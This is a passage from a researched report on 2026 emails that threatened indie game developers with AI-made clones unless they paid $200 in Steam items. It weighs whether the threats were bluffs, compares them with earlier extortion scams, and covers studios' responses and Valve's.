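稲川 gives no name for Mochibe's sender, so little besides its contents connects this email to the earlier two. By 18 October those contents had been public for more than two weeks. The same person may have sent all three emails, or someone may have read about the first and copied it.

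### A 38,400% rise in wishlists

Two days after publishing the email, Mochibe reported that wishlist additions for Dragon's Chronicles had risen 38,400% from the previous day. The figure is in the headline of いわし (2026), *ウィッシュリスト前日比+38,400%！AIクローンゲームで脅迫された日本のインディーSRPG開発者がむしろ宣伝になったと報告*. An increase of that size means 385 times as many additions as the day before.

いわし does not give the previous day's number, so it is hard to tell from the percentage how many people were interested. If one person had wishlisted the game the day before, 385 did so after the news spread, and if ten had, 3,850 did.

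The starting number was probably small, because the rise was a whole multiple. A rise from one wishlist is always a whole multiple, whereas a rise from 40 would be one only about one time in 40. This is weak evidence, since Mochibe or Steam may have rounded the percentage. Even a small start could have led to a very good day. Between two and five additions the day before would mean roughly 770 to 1,925 afterwards, about what How To Market A Game estimates for a day on Steam's "Popular Upcoming" list.

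Some of those people probably wanted to reward a good joke and may never buy a tactical RPG, but Mochibe paid nothing for the wishlists. He thanked people for their kind messages and emailed the sender again to ask for regular threats, since they were such good advertising. He got no answer. He then added the sender to the game's credits as an honorary publicist.

Mochibe's good luck shows that a developer can gain a lot by publishing one of these emails. This is slightly awkward for Weasel Pit, because it means InTheIndie was right that there was a motive. Weasel Pit couldn't have known about Mochibe's result in September, but small developers already know that publicity brings wishlists. A real victim has the same reason to go public as a fake one, so the motive doesn't help much in telling them apart.

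### How many developers received one

Three developers have said publicly that they received the email, and the demands made of them total $600. According to Output Lag, no studio had reported paying by 28 October. Output Lag also described the emails as "a real wave", which may be true, but three named cases are limited evidence for it.

There were probably more cases than those reported. A developer who takes the email for spam and deletes it has little reason to report it, and one who pays has reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment and fear of further demands. The lack of reported payments therefore doesn't mean that nobody paid. A sender who emailed a few hundred studios would need only one or two payments to make the effort worthwhile.

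There may have been further cases in South Korea. At a Valve event there on 27 October, a developer in the audience said that independent studios were receiving these threats. Valve's Tom Giardino said this was the first he had heard of them. The developer does not name any studios in accounts of the exchange, and may have been repeating the news about Mochibe and the others.

In GamesRadar+'s *Valve says devs can fight AI clones on Steam*, the developer describes the threat as "we'll clone your game with AI", whereas Mochibe's sender claimed to have made the clone already. The Korean studios might have received a different email that didn't claim a clone existed, but more likely the developer was summarizing loosely. GamesRadar+ also took the quote from an article that a Korean outlet had translated with the help of AI, so the verb's tense is weak evidence of a different email. GamesRadar+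 itself describes the senders as users of generative AI, but this too is based on the senders' own claims, and nobody has shown that they used AI for anything.

No further recipient is publicly known from November or early December, nor is any payment or arrest, though a small studio's post in another language could easily have been missed. Coverage of AI and small games in those weeks was mostly about the clones themselves. *Deviant Legal Publishes Legal Guide For Studios Whose Games Got AI Cloned* (Steininger, 10 November 2026) covered advice for developers whose games had already been copied. Klepek's feature of 19 November was about copying from viral clips.

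On 1 December, the developer of the unreleased game Drunken Goddess Reflux warned players about fake apps on Google's Play Store that impersonated the game and used its real screenshots without permission (Amber V, 2026, *Drunken Goddess Reflux developer warns about fake Play Store apps*). Nothing connects those apps to the emails. Whoever made the apps had already published them, and could use the screenshots to attract players without first making a convincing copy of the game.

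The senders' deadlines passed long ago. Weasel Pit refused to pay and Mochibe answered with jokes, so if the threats were serious, clones of Iron Pilgrim and Dragon's Chronicles should have appeared within days. By early December, no clones of those games or of Circusar had been reported. A poor copy of a little-known game could go unnoticed on Steam under another title, but the three developers had good reason to look for one and an audience to tell about it.

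## Could the senders have carried out the threat?

In October 2026, someone could probably have made a playable copy of Iron Pilgrim, Circusar or Dragon's Chronicles. Charlie Greenman had built his rotating Tetris in about a day in March, and AI models had improved a good deal since then. 稲川 pointed to a more recent case, a game about punching through walls to escape. Several lookalikes appeared on Roblox the day after its developer posted a clip. All three games are more complicated than Greenman's Tetris or the wall-punching game, so a copy made from footage would have been rough. But a rough copy can still frighten a developer, and the sender only needed a video of it.

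### Signs of a bluff

Copying had become so cheap that the lack of a video in Mochibe's email is hard to excuse. A sender with a real copy of Dragon's Chronicles could have recorded a minute of it and had good reason to. As a rough illustration, suppose that 20 of every 100 such emails come from someone with a real copy, that 18 of those 20 include a video, and that bluffers never attach one. Only two of the 82 emails without a video would then come from someone with a real copy. The 20 is a guess, but a developer who thinks real copies are more common should still lower that estimate a lot when the promised proof doesn't arrive.

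A video wouldn't have proved that the senders could carry out the threat either, since a bluffer could recut the developer's own trailer or generate footage with AI. A playable copy would be much better proof, but opening a program from an extortionist is unsafe.

The near-identical wording and the single price are weaker evidence. They suggest that one person wrote to many studios, but someone with enough coding agents could in principle send every studio the same email and also build a copy of each game. The email's lack of detail counts against this. The wording that 稲川 quoted would fit any unreleased game, and anyone who had spent even a day rebuilding Mochibe's battles could have mentioned a detail of them.

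Furukawa and Mochibe both doubted the threat, judging mainly from the emails. The sender claimed to be ready to release the copy on Steam, so Steam's rules provide separate evidence.

### Getting a clone onto Steam

Almost anyone can publish a game on Steam, but a newcomer can't do it immediately. According to Valve's *Steam Direct*, a publisher pays $100 for each game and, for its first few titles, must wait 30 days between paying and releasing the game. The wait gives Valve time to confirm the publisher's identity. Valve's *Onboarding* tells newcomers to give their legal name, a bank account in the same name, and tax details. An outside company takes two to seven business days to verify the tax details.

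The publisher also has to prepare a store page. According to Valve's *Release Process*, staff usually take three to five business days to review the page, which must then stay public for at least two weeks before the game can come out. Valve's *Review Process* explains that staff also install the game on a freshly wiped machine, check that it runs without frequent crashes, and compare it with the description, screenshots and trailer on its page. The guide doesn't mention comparing it with other developers' games, so a poor clone could pass if it worked and matched its page. The fee and waits were still the same in the autumn of 2026, according to Ziva's *Steam Publishing Cost Calculator*, a software vendor's guide updated on 7 October.

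How soon a sender could release a clone depends on which of these steps they had already completed. A newcomer who started on the day of the email would have to wait at least 30 days, even with a finished game, but could complete the other steps during that time. An established publisher without a public page would need about 17 to 21 days for the page review and the two weeks the page must be up. Only a sender with an approved game and a page at least two weeks old could release the clone as soon as the 24 hours ran out.

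A sender that well prepared would have had better proof than a video. The clone's page would already have been on Steam, and the sender could have linked to it in the email. No account of the three emails mentions such a link. The sender might have disguised the page with another title, but the disguise would have been limited because Valve's reviewers expect the pictures and description to match the game. Publishers also have to contact Valve to change a release date less than 14 days away, which leaves an extortionist little room to time a release around a developer's answer.

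The 24-hour deadline is therefore the least believable part of the threat. The promise to release a copy before the original is easier to believe, because Dragon's Chronicles is not due until the first quarter of 2027. NoGlyph released its haystack game 38 days after the original developer's clip, long enough to include the whole 30-day wait. Even a newcomer who began work on the day of the email could have released a copy of Iron Pilgrim by 30 October, or of Dragon's Chronicles by 17 November. No clone of either game had been reported by early December.

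Publishing would also have been a risky way to punish a developer for not paying. A newcomer would have had to give Valve a legal name and a bank account, then release the game described in an extortion email. Someone with an older publishing account or a borrowed identity might have worried less, but would still have been risking a lot for $200.

### Costs and income

The $100 fee is half what the sender was asking for. It is non-refundable, but Valve pays it back once a game has brought in at least $1,000. Valve's *Steam Direct Fee* also rules out paying with Steam Wallet funds, the store credit people receive for selling items on Steam's own market. A sender therefore couldn't publish a clone of one developer's game with the proceeds from selling another developer's items there.

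The low price is a reason to doubt the threat. After Steam's usual 30% cut and the $100 fee, a clone needs only about $430 in sales to leave its publisher with $200. Anyone with a clone that could sell more than that would earn more by publishing it than by accepting $200 to withhold it. They could also take the $200 and publish it anyway.

The table below compares three ways of running the scheme for a month. The figures are illustrative, and the shares of developers who pay are assumed. One sender bluffs, building nothing and writing to 1,000 studios. The other two each build one clone a day and send the developer a video, so the share assumed to pay is higher for them. One of these two also pays Steam's fee so that each clone is ready to release.

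| | Bluffer | Builder with a video | Builder ready to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studios emailed | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Share that pay $200 | 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Payments | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Income | $1,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Steam fees | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Left over | $1,000 | $600 | −$2,400 |

The bluffer earns the most and does almost no work. The builder who stops at the video gets $600 for a month's labor, less the cost of the AI tools. The builder who pays the fees would recover them only if half of the recipients gave in. That builder could make up the loss by selling the 27 clones whose targets refused, if each brought in about $127, but this would be ordinary cloning, which doesn't require threatening emails.

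These results depend heavily on how many people pay, and nobody knows the real figure for the clone emails, which could be tiny. In 2008 Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals use to send spam, and counted 28 sales from 350 million pharmacy emails. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2019) cites that result. At that rate, one sale for every 12.5 million emails, the bluffer's 1,000 emails would bring in less than two cents on average.

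A developer who has just read about AI clones is much more likely to respond to a threat than a stranger is to respond to an advertisement for pills. Bluffing also costs very little. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues report prices of $100 to $500 for sending a million spam emails, so 1,000 would cost at most 50 cents. Addresses should be easy to find, because Valve requires every store page to include a support contact, which can be an email address.

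### Earlier threats with nothing behind them

In 2018, spammers began emailing people to say they had hacked the recipient's computer and obtained compromising videos or photos. They threatened to send these to the recipient's contacts unless the recipient paid in Bitcoin. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues studied 4,340,736 of these "sextortion" emails, which a security company's spam filter had caught. The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses. Bitcoin transactions are public, so the researchers could check which addresses had received money. They found that 245 had.

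They then searched for related addresses, kept the payments that were close to the sums in the emails, and removed transfers that seemed to be the spammers moving their own money. This left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments, worth $1.30 million to $1.35 million over 11 months, or about $577 each. If the spammers had rented a botnet for $10,000 a month, their profit would have been roughly $1.2 million.

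These figures don't give a payment rate. The filter had stopped every email in the collection, so the money must have come from people who received other emails with the same addresses. The researchers also regard their total as a minimum.

Many of the spammers included one of the recipient's real passwords to make the hacking story more convincing. The researchers checked a sample of these passwords and found about half of them in old public leaks. A leaked password is an easy way to make a threat look credible, but it doesn't prove that anyone has a video. Mochibe's sender offered nothing similar. The spammers didn't ask for more money when they had a password, but their average demand varied by language, from $249 in Spanish to $745 in English. The $200 demanded from game developers was below the Spanish average.

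Businesses have also paid extortionists who were bluffing. Starting in March 2016, a group calling itself the Armada Collective emailed companies and threatened to knock their websites offline with a flood of traffic unless they paid 10 to 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000. In *Empty DDoS Threats*, Prince (2016) reported that more than 100 existing and potential customers of his company, Cloudflare, had received the emails. Cloudflare and the other security firms it asked found no attacks by the group. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so it had no commercial reason to play down the danger.

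The group often gave several victims the same Bitcoin address and the same price, so it couldn't tell which of them had paid. Nearly all the companies Cloudflare knew about had refused to pay, but an analyst at Chainalysis traced more than $100,000 in payments to the group. At the lowest price, about 22 payments would reach that sum.

The group had borrowed its name from an earlier gang that really did attack websites, and it invited victims to look the name up online. The emails stopped soon after Prince's article became the first search result. Cloudflare's *Lizard Squad Ransom Threats* reports that within days other companies were getting similar threats from a "Lizard Squad". If publicity ends the clone emails, their sender could start again with a new name and a different story.

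These cases show that an empty threat can make money, but they differ from the clone emails. A sextortion spammer in 2018 couldn't produce a real video of a stranger from an email address. The developers who received clone emails had already published the material a copier would need, and a coding agent could do much of the work in a day. A developer also can't rule out that a copy exists, whereas some people who receive a sextortion email know that there was nothing to film, so the clone threat deserves more attention than ordinary spam. Prince warned that some groups that threatened websites did carry out their threats, and a future clone extortionist could too.

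The clone threat is also weaker than sextortion in some ways. People who receive a sextortion email may be too ashamed to tell anyone, but a developer has nothing to be ashamed of, can warn other developers in public, and may even gain wishlists by doing so, as Mochibe did. There are also far fewer potential victims, because almost anyone can be sent a sextortion email, while only a limited number of studios have an unreleased game. Many of those studios read the same news.

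### Getting paid in Steam items

Steam items are attractive to an extortionist because Valve doesn't give them back. According to Valve's *Steam Trading*, Steam Support won't return items lost in an unfair trade, and makes no exceptions. Valve used to restore lost items by creating duplicates, but it stopped because extra copies reduce the value of all the others. A developer can report the account that received the items, and Valve can ban it from trading and from Steam's market. If Valve did this before the extortionist sold the items, they would be much harder to turn into money.

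Steam's security measures can delay the trade an extortionist demands. Valve's *Steam Trade and Market Holds* explains that Steam can hold items for up to 15 days unless the person giving them away has used Valve's phone authenticator for at least the past seven days. The hold is one day for people who have been Steam friends for more than a year, which an extortionist and a victim are unlikely to be. A developer without the authenticator could be unable to deliver the items within 24 hours, even if they agreed to the trade at once. They could also cancel the trade during the hold, but would then be unable to trade for seven days. A developer who already used the authenticator could hand over the items immediately.

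Counter-Strike 2 items have a further safeguard called Trade Protection. According to PC Gamer's *Steam will let you reverse your last 7 days of CS2*, the new owner gets the items immediately but can't pass them on for seven days, during which the previous owner can reverse the trade. Valve introduced this for people whose accounts had been hijacked, but PC Gamer saw nothing to stop users from reversing trades they regretted.

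Reversing a trade undoes every protected trade from the past week and blocks the account from trading and selling for 30 days, according to csdb.gg's *CS2 Trade Protection Update*, a guide for people who trade these items. That would bother a regular trader but would hardly affect a developer who had bought items only to pay an extortionist. The extortionist would also have to wait for cash, because outside marketplaces hold back payouts during the protection period, according to csdb.gg's *How to Trade CS2 Skins Safely*.

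An extortionist who understood these rules would ask for items from a game without Trade Protection. Valve said in 2025 that it planned to extend the feature to more games, which would leave fewer games without it. Accounts of the emails don't identify the items the sender wanted.

Payment in items also makes the scheme harder to measure. Researchers could count sextortion payments because anyone can inspect Bitcoin transactions. Outsiders have no similar record of Steam trades, so if a developer paid and kept quiet, probably only Valve could find out.

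### What $200 would buy

Paying helps a developer only if the sender has a clone, would otherwise release it, and will keep the promise to hold it back. If there is a 1% chance that all three are true, paying $200 makes sense only if the clone would cost the developer more than $20,000. That is a very large loss to expect from a clone of a game with a few thousand wishlists.

The sender would also learn who pays, because a Steam trade comes from a particular account. A sender who had received $200 once would know whom to ask again. The Armada Collective, by contrast, often couldn't tell which of its victims had paid. Cloudflare's *DDoS Ransom* (2017) advised victims never to pay, because payments allow extortion groups to continue. Valve warns users against giving away items in the expectation of getting something back later.

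Paying one copier also would not stop anyone else from working from the same clip. If the maker of one haystack clone had demanded $200 and kept the bargain, Nas would still have faced at least 13 others.

A developer who gets one of these emails also has more time than the sender claims. Searching Steam's upcoming games for a copy takes a few minutes, and if the clone doesn't have a page yet, it can't come out on Steam for at least two weeks.

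## October and November 2026: studios hide their work or release early

Journalists have linked only one developer's change of plans directly to the extortion emails. tomo-mana, joint head of the Japanese studio GREENHORN, had been posting twice-weekly updates on Project Solaris, a story-driven role-playing game in which players build a deck of cards. 松本 reported on 5 October that tomo-mana had announced an end to the posts after news of the demands on Weasel Pit and Psicodart reached Japan.

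The reason tomo-mana gave had little to do with extortion. GREENHORN works fast, but a copier would struggle to work out everything the game needs, so tomo-mana thought it better to hold back progress posts until it was clear they wouldn't make copying easy. The emails seem to have mattered mainly because they spread news of what AI could do, which they would have done even if the threats were bluffs.

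A story may protect a game from cloning better than secrecy does. Laura Michet, who makes text-heavy games, suggests on her blog that they suffer less from cloners, since the copier still has to write or generate a story. She understands why few people would choose text for that reason: it looks dull in a screenshot, and anyone who has watched a streamer finish a story game already knows how it ends.

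### Closed demos and playtests

Two weeks after Weasel Pit's report, larger studios began to withdraw things people could play. None of them mentioned the emails.

Alliance Arts, the publisher and co-developer of Drunken Goddess Reflux, cancelled the public demo planned for 19 October, according to its announcement quoted in *A Game Studio Has Cancelled Their Steam Demo* (Parreno, 2026). In this drinking game modeled on Russian roulette, the player faces a female demon, picks one of three shots of alcohol, and can cheat. Alliance Arts feared that somebody would use AI or other tools to imitate the game's presentation and play, and release the imitation first. It instead offered closed online sessions to a limited number of people who agreed to its rules.

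The studio's second reason, according to GamesRadar+'s *Devs are canceling their demos*, was that it had decided it couldn't enforce its planned restrictions on what players could post or stream from the demo. Closed sessions would solve both problems, so it is hard to tell whether the fear of AI would have been enough on its own. The announcement was out by 16 October, so the haystack code dispute of 17 October and Mochibe's email of the 18th can't have prompted it.

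A few days later, Digital Sun, the studio behind Moonlighter, decided to limit the playtest of its next game, ReVamp, in which the player is Dracula and builds and rearranges a castle to keep attackers out. The studio had planned to let a large group try the game through Steam. Games Jobs Direct's *ReVamp Developer Digital Sun Restricts Playtest Over AI Cloning Fears* (2026) reported that it would instead start with a smaller test on the chat service Discord on 29 October and open the game more widely later. Digital Sun told its followers that recent news of games being reverse-engineered and cloned before release had made a large public version too risky. This concern sounds much more like the haystack dispute than like an email demanding $200. The studio added that it knew other developers felt the same way, a remark that PC Gamer used in the headline of *Moonlighter studio won't host a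 public playtest of its next game*.

YNOT, two sisters in South Korea, took down the Steam demo of their game Spookitchen on 20 October, the second day of Next Fest, because somebody had told them three days earlier that a copier was using AI to reproduce the whole game. In Spookitchen, up to four players gather ingredients, invent recipes and cook for monsters. Accounts of the case don't identify the copier or describe the copy, and *AI模倣作が登場の疑惑でレストラン経営シム注目作もデモ版配信停止* (ずんこ。, 2026) mentions no demand for money. Like the developers who received the emails, YNOT had to decide what to do about a copy based on what somebody had told them.

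The sisters lost players' feedback when they withdrew the demo. They said a good game needs it, and that hearing from players had been one of the pleasures of making theirs. Output Lag reported that they called the withdrawal "only a temporary measure" and hoped speaking out would show that even a small unreleased game is not easy to steal.

Withdrawing a demo does little to stop someone who has already downloaded it from copying the game. A closed playtest protects the files better because fewer people receive them and the studio knows something about who they are, although testers may still have the files on their own computers. Neither measure hides what the public has already seen. Drunken Goddess Reflux had trailers and a store page, and its central rule can be explained in a sentence. The fake Play Store apps of December relied on the game's screenshots, which Alliance Arts couldn't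 have withheld without giving up much of its marketing.

Other studios kept their games public and tagged them "ORIGINAL", according to Output Lag. Studio Bitdot's red label on the haystack game is the best-known example. A label helps buyers who already know copies exist. The studio loses no players by adding one, but a copier can add the same label.

Developers feared being copied with AI before the extortion emails began. In mid-July, *AI Is Already Generating A Flood Of Indie Game Clones* (Zwiezen, 2026) quoted a developer whose unfinished game people had copied with AI as saying that "you get this anxiety anytime you post anything". Lucas Pope had voiced much the same worry in April. Alliance Arts, Digital Sun and YNOT would probably have made the same decisions without the emails.

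### More than 7,000 demos

Very few studios hid their games. Deviant Legal cites one tracker's count of 7,310 demos at the October Next Fest, which ran from the 19th to the 26th. Simon Carless, founder of the research company GameDiscoverCo, gave a figure of 7,100 on the second day, and noted in *Should your game discovery plans change due to AI & decompilation?* (2026) that the trend had pointed to about 5,000. CriticalPixel's *Steam Next Fest 2026* (2026) put the number at over 8,000, which matches the number of entries on a press preview page, though some of those entries may never have offered a demo.

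Cartic P (2026), in *Steam Next Fest is not a gamejam*, compared the event with two earlier ones:

| Next Fest | Demos | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 2,960 | about 17% |
| June 2026 | 4,382 | 26.5% |
| October 2026 | 7,000 to 8,200 | up to 36% |

Other counts of AI use differ. Washenko (2026), in *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*, gave a lower figure for June, and Deviant Legal gives a much higher one for October, about 49% of the more than 8,000 preview entries. Deviant Legal and the tracker must have counted disclosures differently, because entries that dropped out before the event can't explain the October gap. At 49%, 3,920 of 8,000 entries disclosed AI. Even if all 690 entries missing from the tracker's count had been among them, 44% of the remaining 7,310 would still have disclosed it. Carless (2026) warned in the subtitle of *The hidden AI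 signifier in Next Fest* that nobody can "just add up public AI disclosures".

The higher figure is plausible because it is close to the share among games released that month. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026), which covers 63,600 Steam releases, reports that 49.9% of October's games disclosed AI content, up from 1.7% in January 2024.

None of these percentages measures cloning. Dragon's Chronicles, for example, discloses AI use in some of its pictures and voices, but it was the target of a threat, not a copy. The number of demos matters more to a studio deciding whether to take part. If players' total time had stayed the same, the average demo in October 2026 would have got about 40% as much attention as a year earlier. Sharing a game with strangers had become riskier, and the studio could expect less attention in return.

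GamesRadar+'s *As Steam Next Fest gets bigger and more crowded with free demos* reported around the start of December that some developers were "still finding wins" at Next Fest.

### Sloppy Forgeries

In Jonah Warren's game Sloppy Forgeries, players copy a famous painting with clumsy tools and too little time. Warren had shown versions in public since 2018. In 2026 he posted clips on Instagram, as marketing guides recommend, and they drew tens of thousands of views. Commenters told him not to let Roblox developers see the clips. Klepek found that in May one commenter joked about copying the game on Roblox and "monetizing it heavily".

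A little over a month later, on 25 June, a game called Closest Painting Wins appeared on Roblox. People have played it more than 4.5 million times. Its creator, faderanat, credits Sloppy Forgeries as the inspiration, but Roblox offers no way to link to the original. Warren suspects that the credit is mainly meant to make the copy show up in Google searches. faderanat didn't answer Klepek's questions and has never contacted Warren.

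It is not known whether faderanat used AI. Roblox provides AI tools for its creators and doesn't require them to disclose what they used. A practiced Roblox developer could also easily have built a simple painting game by hand in a month. The clone reached a huge audience before the original went on sale, but it can't be counted as an AI clone.

The idea was not entirely Warren's, either. Klepek compares the game to Pictionary and mentions two 2023 games about forging pictures, Clone-a-Lisa and Forgeous. He thinks Warren's game is distinctive because of how it simplifies the paintings, which brushes and colors it allows, how it shows the scores, and the pressure of competing with other people.

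Warren had planned to spend a few more months on features he wanted at launch, but he released the game in November, in a very crowded season, because he feared further copies. He was most bothered that somebody could now copy a game before its release. He said he would not mind copies that came out afterwards, because he would "at least have made my mark". That was the situation with Scale the Depths, which was already on sale when its makers credited AI clones with promoting it, as Rowe (2026) reported in June in *Indie devs behind viral fishing game*.

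Closest Painting Wins had been out for almost five months, so releasing early could not put Warren ahead of it but could give the next copier less time.

Carless doubts that the Roblox game cost Warren many sales. He told Klepek that Roblox has "a largely parallel audience to Steam", so developers copied there can feel flattered and needn't assume they are losing buyers. But he still took such a copy as a sign that the developer should release the original as quickly as possible.

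He is probably right about most of the players. Many are children, and the Roblox game is free to try. But at 4.5 million plays, one lost sale for every 1,000 would come to 4,500 copies, a serious loss for a small game. One for every 100,000 would come to 45. Some Roblox players may also look up the game named in the credit, which would add sales. Warren's sales figures would not show the clone's overall effect, because nobody knows how many copies he would have sold without it.

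### The case for showing a game early

Chris Zukowski, who writes the blog How To Market A Game under the name zukalous, thinks hiding is the bigger mistake. On 28 October he told developers to keep marketing early and releasing demos. He gave three conditions for a harmful clone: an undistinctive art style, an extremely viral idea and a well-explored genre. Few games are at risk by these criteria.

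zukalous argues that hiding a game is worse for a studio than being cloned. He describes Steam's customers as devoted hobbyists who spend heavily on games and want good ones. There are more of them than ever, with a record 43 million people on Steam at once on 11 October, and he says demos are still the best way to get their attention. In his view, a studio that releases its game without any announcement, a "shadow drop", gives up most of its chance of being noticed to avoid a copy that would probably never have come. He makes a partial exception for games built on a quick gimmick, but even then he advises having a Steam page ready and a demo close behind.

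A hypothetical example shows why he may well be right for most studios. Suppose that a demo brings in a fifth of a game's sales and that a successful clone would take away half of the game's sales. Withholding the demo then raises expected sales only if releasing it would add more than a 40% chance of such a clone. The real risk is far smaller. NoGlyph's accusation against Little Field is the only case described here in which a developer traced an unauthorized copy to a demo. Even if copiers had secretly used 100 of the 7,310 Next Fest demos, the risk to each would have been about 1.4%.

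The average is less useful to a developer whose clip has just had millions of views. Nas's haystack game was much more likely to attract copiers than a typical Next Fest demo, and zukalous's three conditions are meant to identify such games in advance.

The three conditions fit the autumn's cases only in part. Spookitchen belongs to a familiar genre, but it had cute characters of its own and far fewer views than the haystack clip's 50 million. Drunken Goddess Reflux was popular enough to worry its publisher, but its demon and presentation are a large part of its appeal. By the three conditions, both studios could have left their demos public. That may be correct, but the lack of a known successful clone doesn't prove it, because both studios took precautions.

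Sloppy Forgeries is harder to fit to the rule. Other games had explored the idea, but Warren's clips had tens of thousands of views, and his treatment of the paintings was a deliberate style. The game clearly met only one of the conditions, yet its clone was played millions of times. The rule still holds if a clone on Roblox takes few sales from a game on Steam, as Carless believes. But it doesn't cover the other harm to Warren, who spent the summer checking the clone's statistics and gave up months of planned work.

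There is even less data on how much hiding a game hurts it. Before the demo was cancelled, Drunken Goddess Reflux was already the 65th most-wishlisted unreleased game on Steam. On 20 October, days after the news broke, it ranked 11th on Carless's list of games gaining wishlists fastest. So cancelling the demo didn't stop people from wishlisting the game. It may even have helped, since the decision was reported around the world, much as Mochibe gained wishlists by publishing his email.

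A rank can't show how many more people would have wishlisted the game after playing a demo. Alliance Arts also had advantages that few studios have, because it had published the hit Needy Streamer Overload and had thousands of players waiting. A studio with 500 wishlists that quietly cancels its demo will not make the news, and the next studio to do so will be even less newsworthy. Walt Destler is a better comparison for a studio like that. His game drew millions of video views before it had a Steam page where viewers could wishlist it.

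### A shorter wait before release

Alex Nichiporchik, chief executive of the publisher tinyBuild, instead suggests reducing the risk by leaving less time between announcing a game and selling it. His company publishes the cyberpunk shopkeeping game Probably Stolen. He expects time to market to be the industry's biggest talking point for the next six months, GamesRadar+ reported on 23 November.

He thinks it is more important for developers to ask how to make their games harder to copy, and he puts most weight on game feel. He says even outsourcing companies with proper designers and plenty of reference material fail to reproduce it. He also says games sell better the longer people play them, which would favor games with enough content to last.

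Shortening the wait between announcement and release conflicts with zukalous's advice to start marketing early, unless the studio can finish sooner. A studio can announce later and lose months of wishlists, or release earlier and leave things out, as Warren did. Announcing late is easier for a publisher that can promote the game to people who bought its earlier ones. A first-time developer usually has no such audience and needs the months before release to find one.

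For most small studios, the sensible compromise is to keep showing the game but delay the parts that would help a copier most. They can post clips without publishing a detailed design, as Kamaboko did with the manual for his typing game, and release a demo weeks before the full game rather than a year before. A copier who starts from that demo has little time to get through Steam's 30-day wait for new publishers.

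## 27 October 2026: Valve's answer and the stores' rules

Valve gave its first public answer on the extortion emails on 27 October, nearly four weeks after Weasel Pit's report, in response to a developer's question at Steam Indie Connect. Valve held the event in South Korea with a local games festival and the Korea Creative Content Agency. The developer understood the advice to show games before release, but said such threats could make people hesitate, and asked whether Steam offered any protection.

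Tom Giardino of Valve's Steam business team said he was sorry to hear it. *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones* (Lee, 2026) reported that he considered extortion closer to a matter for law enforcement than for a game platform, but asked developers to report cases to Valve. The translations differ on how much help he offered. In Lee's English report, published by the Korean outlet Inven, Valve wants to help "in whatever way we can", while in Output Lag's translation of Inven's Korean transcript, Giardino wants to help "in some way". He presumably spoke English, so both versions are probably English translations of a Korean translation, and neither is a reliable guide to his exact words.

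Giardino was less worried about clones than some headlines suggested. PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem* goes further than Lee's report that people had always spotted good ideas at Next Fest and rushed out something similar, and that AI had made them faster. Giardino said Valve didn't want to be a gatekeeper and that developers should decide for themselves whether to use AI.

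He advised developers to build a community around the game, with a website and regular contact with players, though he admitted that this takes time and isn't enough alone. He also advised them to keep improving the game instead of "relying on a single mechanic that someone can easily copy". He compared this to Valve's approach to piracy. The company has never been aggressive about copy protection and prefers to make the legitimate version the best one available.

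The comparison works well for a game already on sale, because its developer can add to it every month and a clone soon looks old. It works less well for an unreleased game, because players can't yet buy the better version. Freya Holmér had one mechanic and 50 seconds of footage when the copies of her rotating Tetris began to appear. The advice also doesn't help against a 24-hour deadline, although Takashi Mochibe's existing audience probably made it easier for him to laugh at the email he received.

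### A slower queue in November

A week later Valve changed the review that every game must pass before release. Valve's *Updates to the Pre-Release Review Process* (2026), published on 3 November, explained the changes and how to get through review faster. Developers now have to run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, and confirm that Steam will install any extra software it needs. GamesRadar+'s *Valve cracks down on Steam game submission process* quoted Valve's explanation, a "significant increase in submissions", and noted that the explanation didn't mention AI.

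Dent's *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (2026) attributes the change to a flood of new games, many of them made with AI. That is probably right, since about half of October's new releases disclosed AI content. Releases were already rising earlier in the year. The research firm Sensor Tower counted about 12,000 in the first half, 19% more than a year earlier (Inven Global, *Approximately 12,000 Releases in H1, Up 19% Year-over-Year*, 2026).

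None of the new checks tests for copying, and the review backlog probably slowed copiers more than the checklist did. Kerr (2026), in *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days*, attributed the delay to the number of games Valve had to review again. Reviews had usually taken three to five business days. If store pages wait as long as finished games, an established publisher starting a new page would need about a month to get a clone on sale, up from about three weeks.

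Original developers wait in the same queue. Probably Game's *Dealing with Steam Delays* polled developers in its community, and about 70% of those who answered said the delays had affected their plans. One of them, Berk, had submitted his identity and tax details on 25 September. On 3 November the company that checks them asked for his identification again, and he still had no Steam page where people could wishlist his game. Probably Game couldn't tell whether the review backlog had caused his delay. The wait doesn't hurt an extortionist who has no clone to release, but a developer hurrying to release before a copier, as Jonah Warren did with Sloppy Forgeries, now has to allow more than two weeks for it.

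### What Valve forbids and what its reviewers catch

Steam's published rules don't mention clones. Valve tells publishers not to release content they don't own or have adequate rights to, or content that is illegal where they sell it. Whether a clone breaks either rule depends on what it took from the original. The rules also ban games with advertising-based business models. Many free phone clones, including those from Voodoo, the publisher of Hole.io, earn money from ads, so their publishers would need another source of revenue on Steam.

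Every publisher also promises Valve that its game contains nothing infringing. According to Valve's *Content Survey*, reviewers check that promise before release, so Valve can stop a clone before anyone buys it. Valve has refused games over rights before. PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam* described a game that Valve rejected in 2023 because of doubts about who owned its few obviously AI-generated assets. Techdirt's *Valve Blocks Indie Dev Game* covered a dinosaur card game that Valve blocked for using material that belonged to the game's own developer.

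But reviewers have also let through entire stolen games. bo3.gg (2025) reported that in June 2025 an unknown publisher calling itself "me" or "myself" put more than 70 games on Steam without permission. Their developers had originally published them on itch.io, a store popular with small independent studios. Most came down only after the developers complained, and the publisher's account stayed active. At Steam's usual fee of $100 a game, the total should have been at least $7,000, which evidently didn't deter the uploader. If reviewers miss stolen games, they are unlikely to notice a clone, which is a new program that only plays like someone else's game.

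Valve could catch some stolen files automatically by comparing the files of games on Steam. If NoGlyph distributed its haystack demo through Steam, for example, Valve had the demo's files and Little Field's, and could have searched them for matching code. A person would have to check any matches, because unrelated games often share an engine and bought artwork. The comparison would also miss a clone made from a clip.

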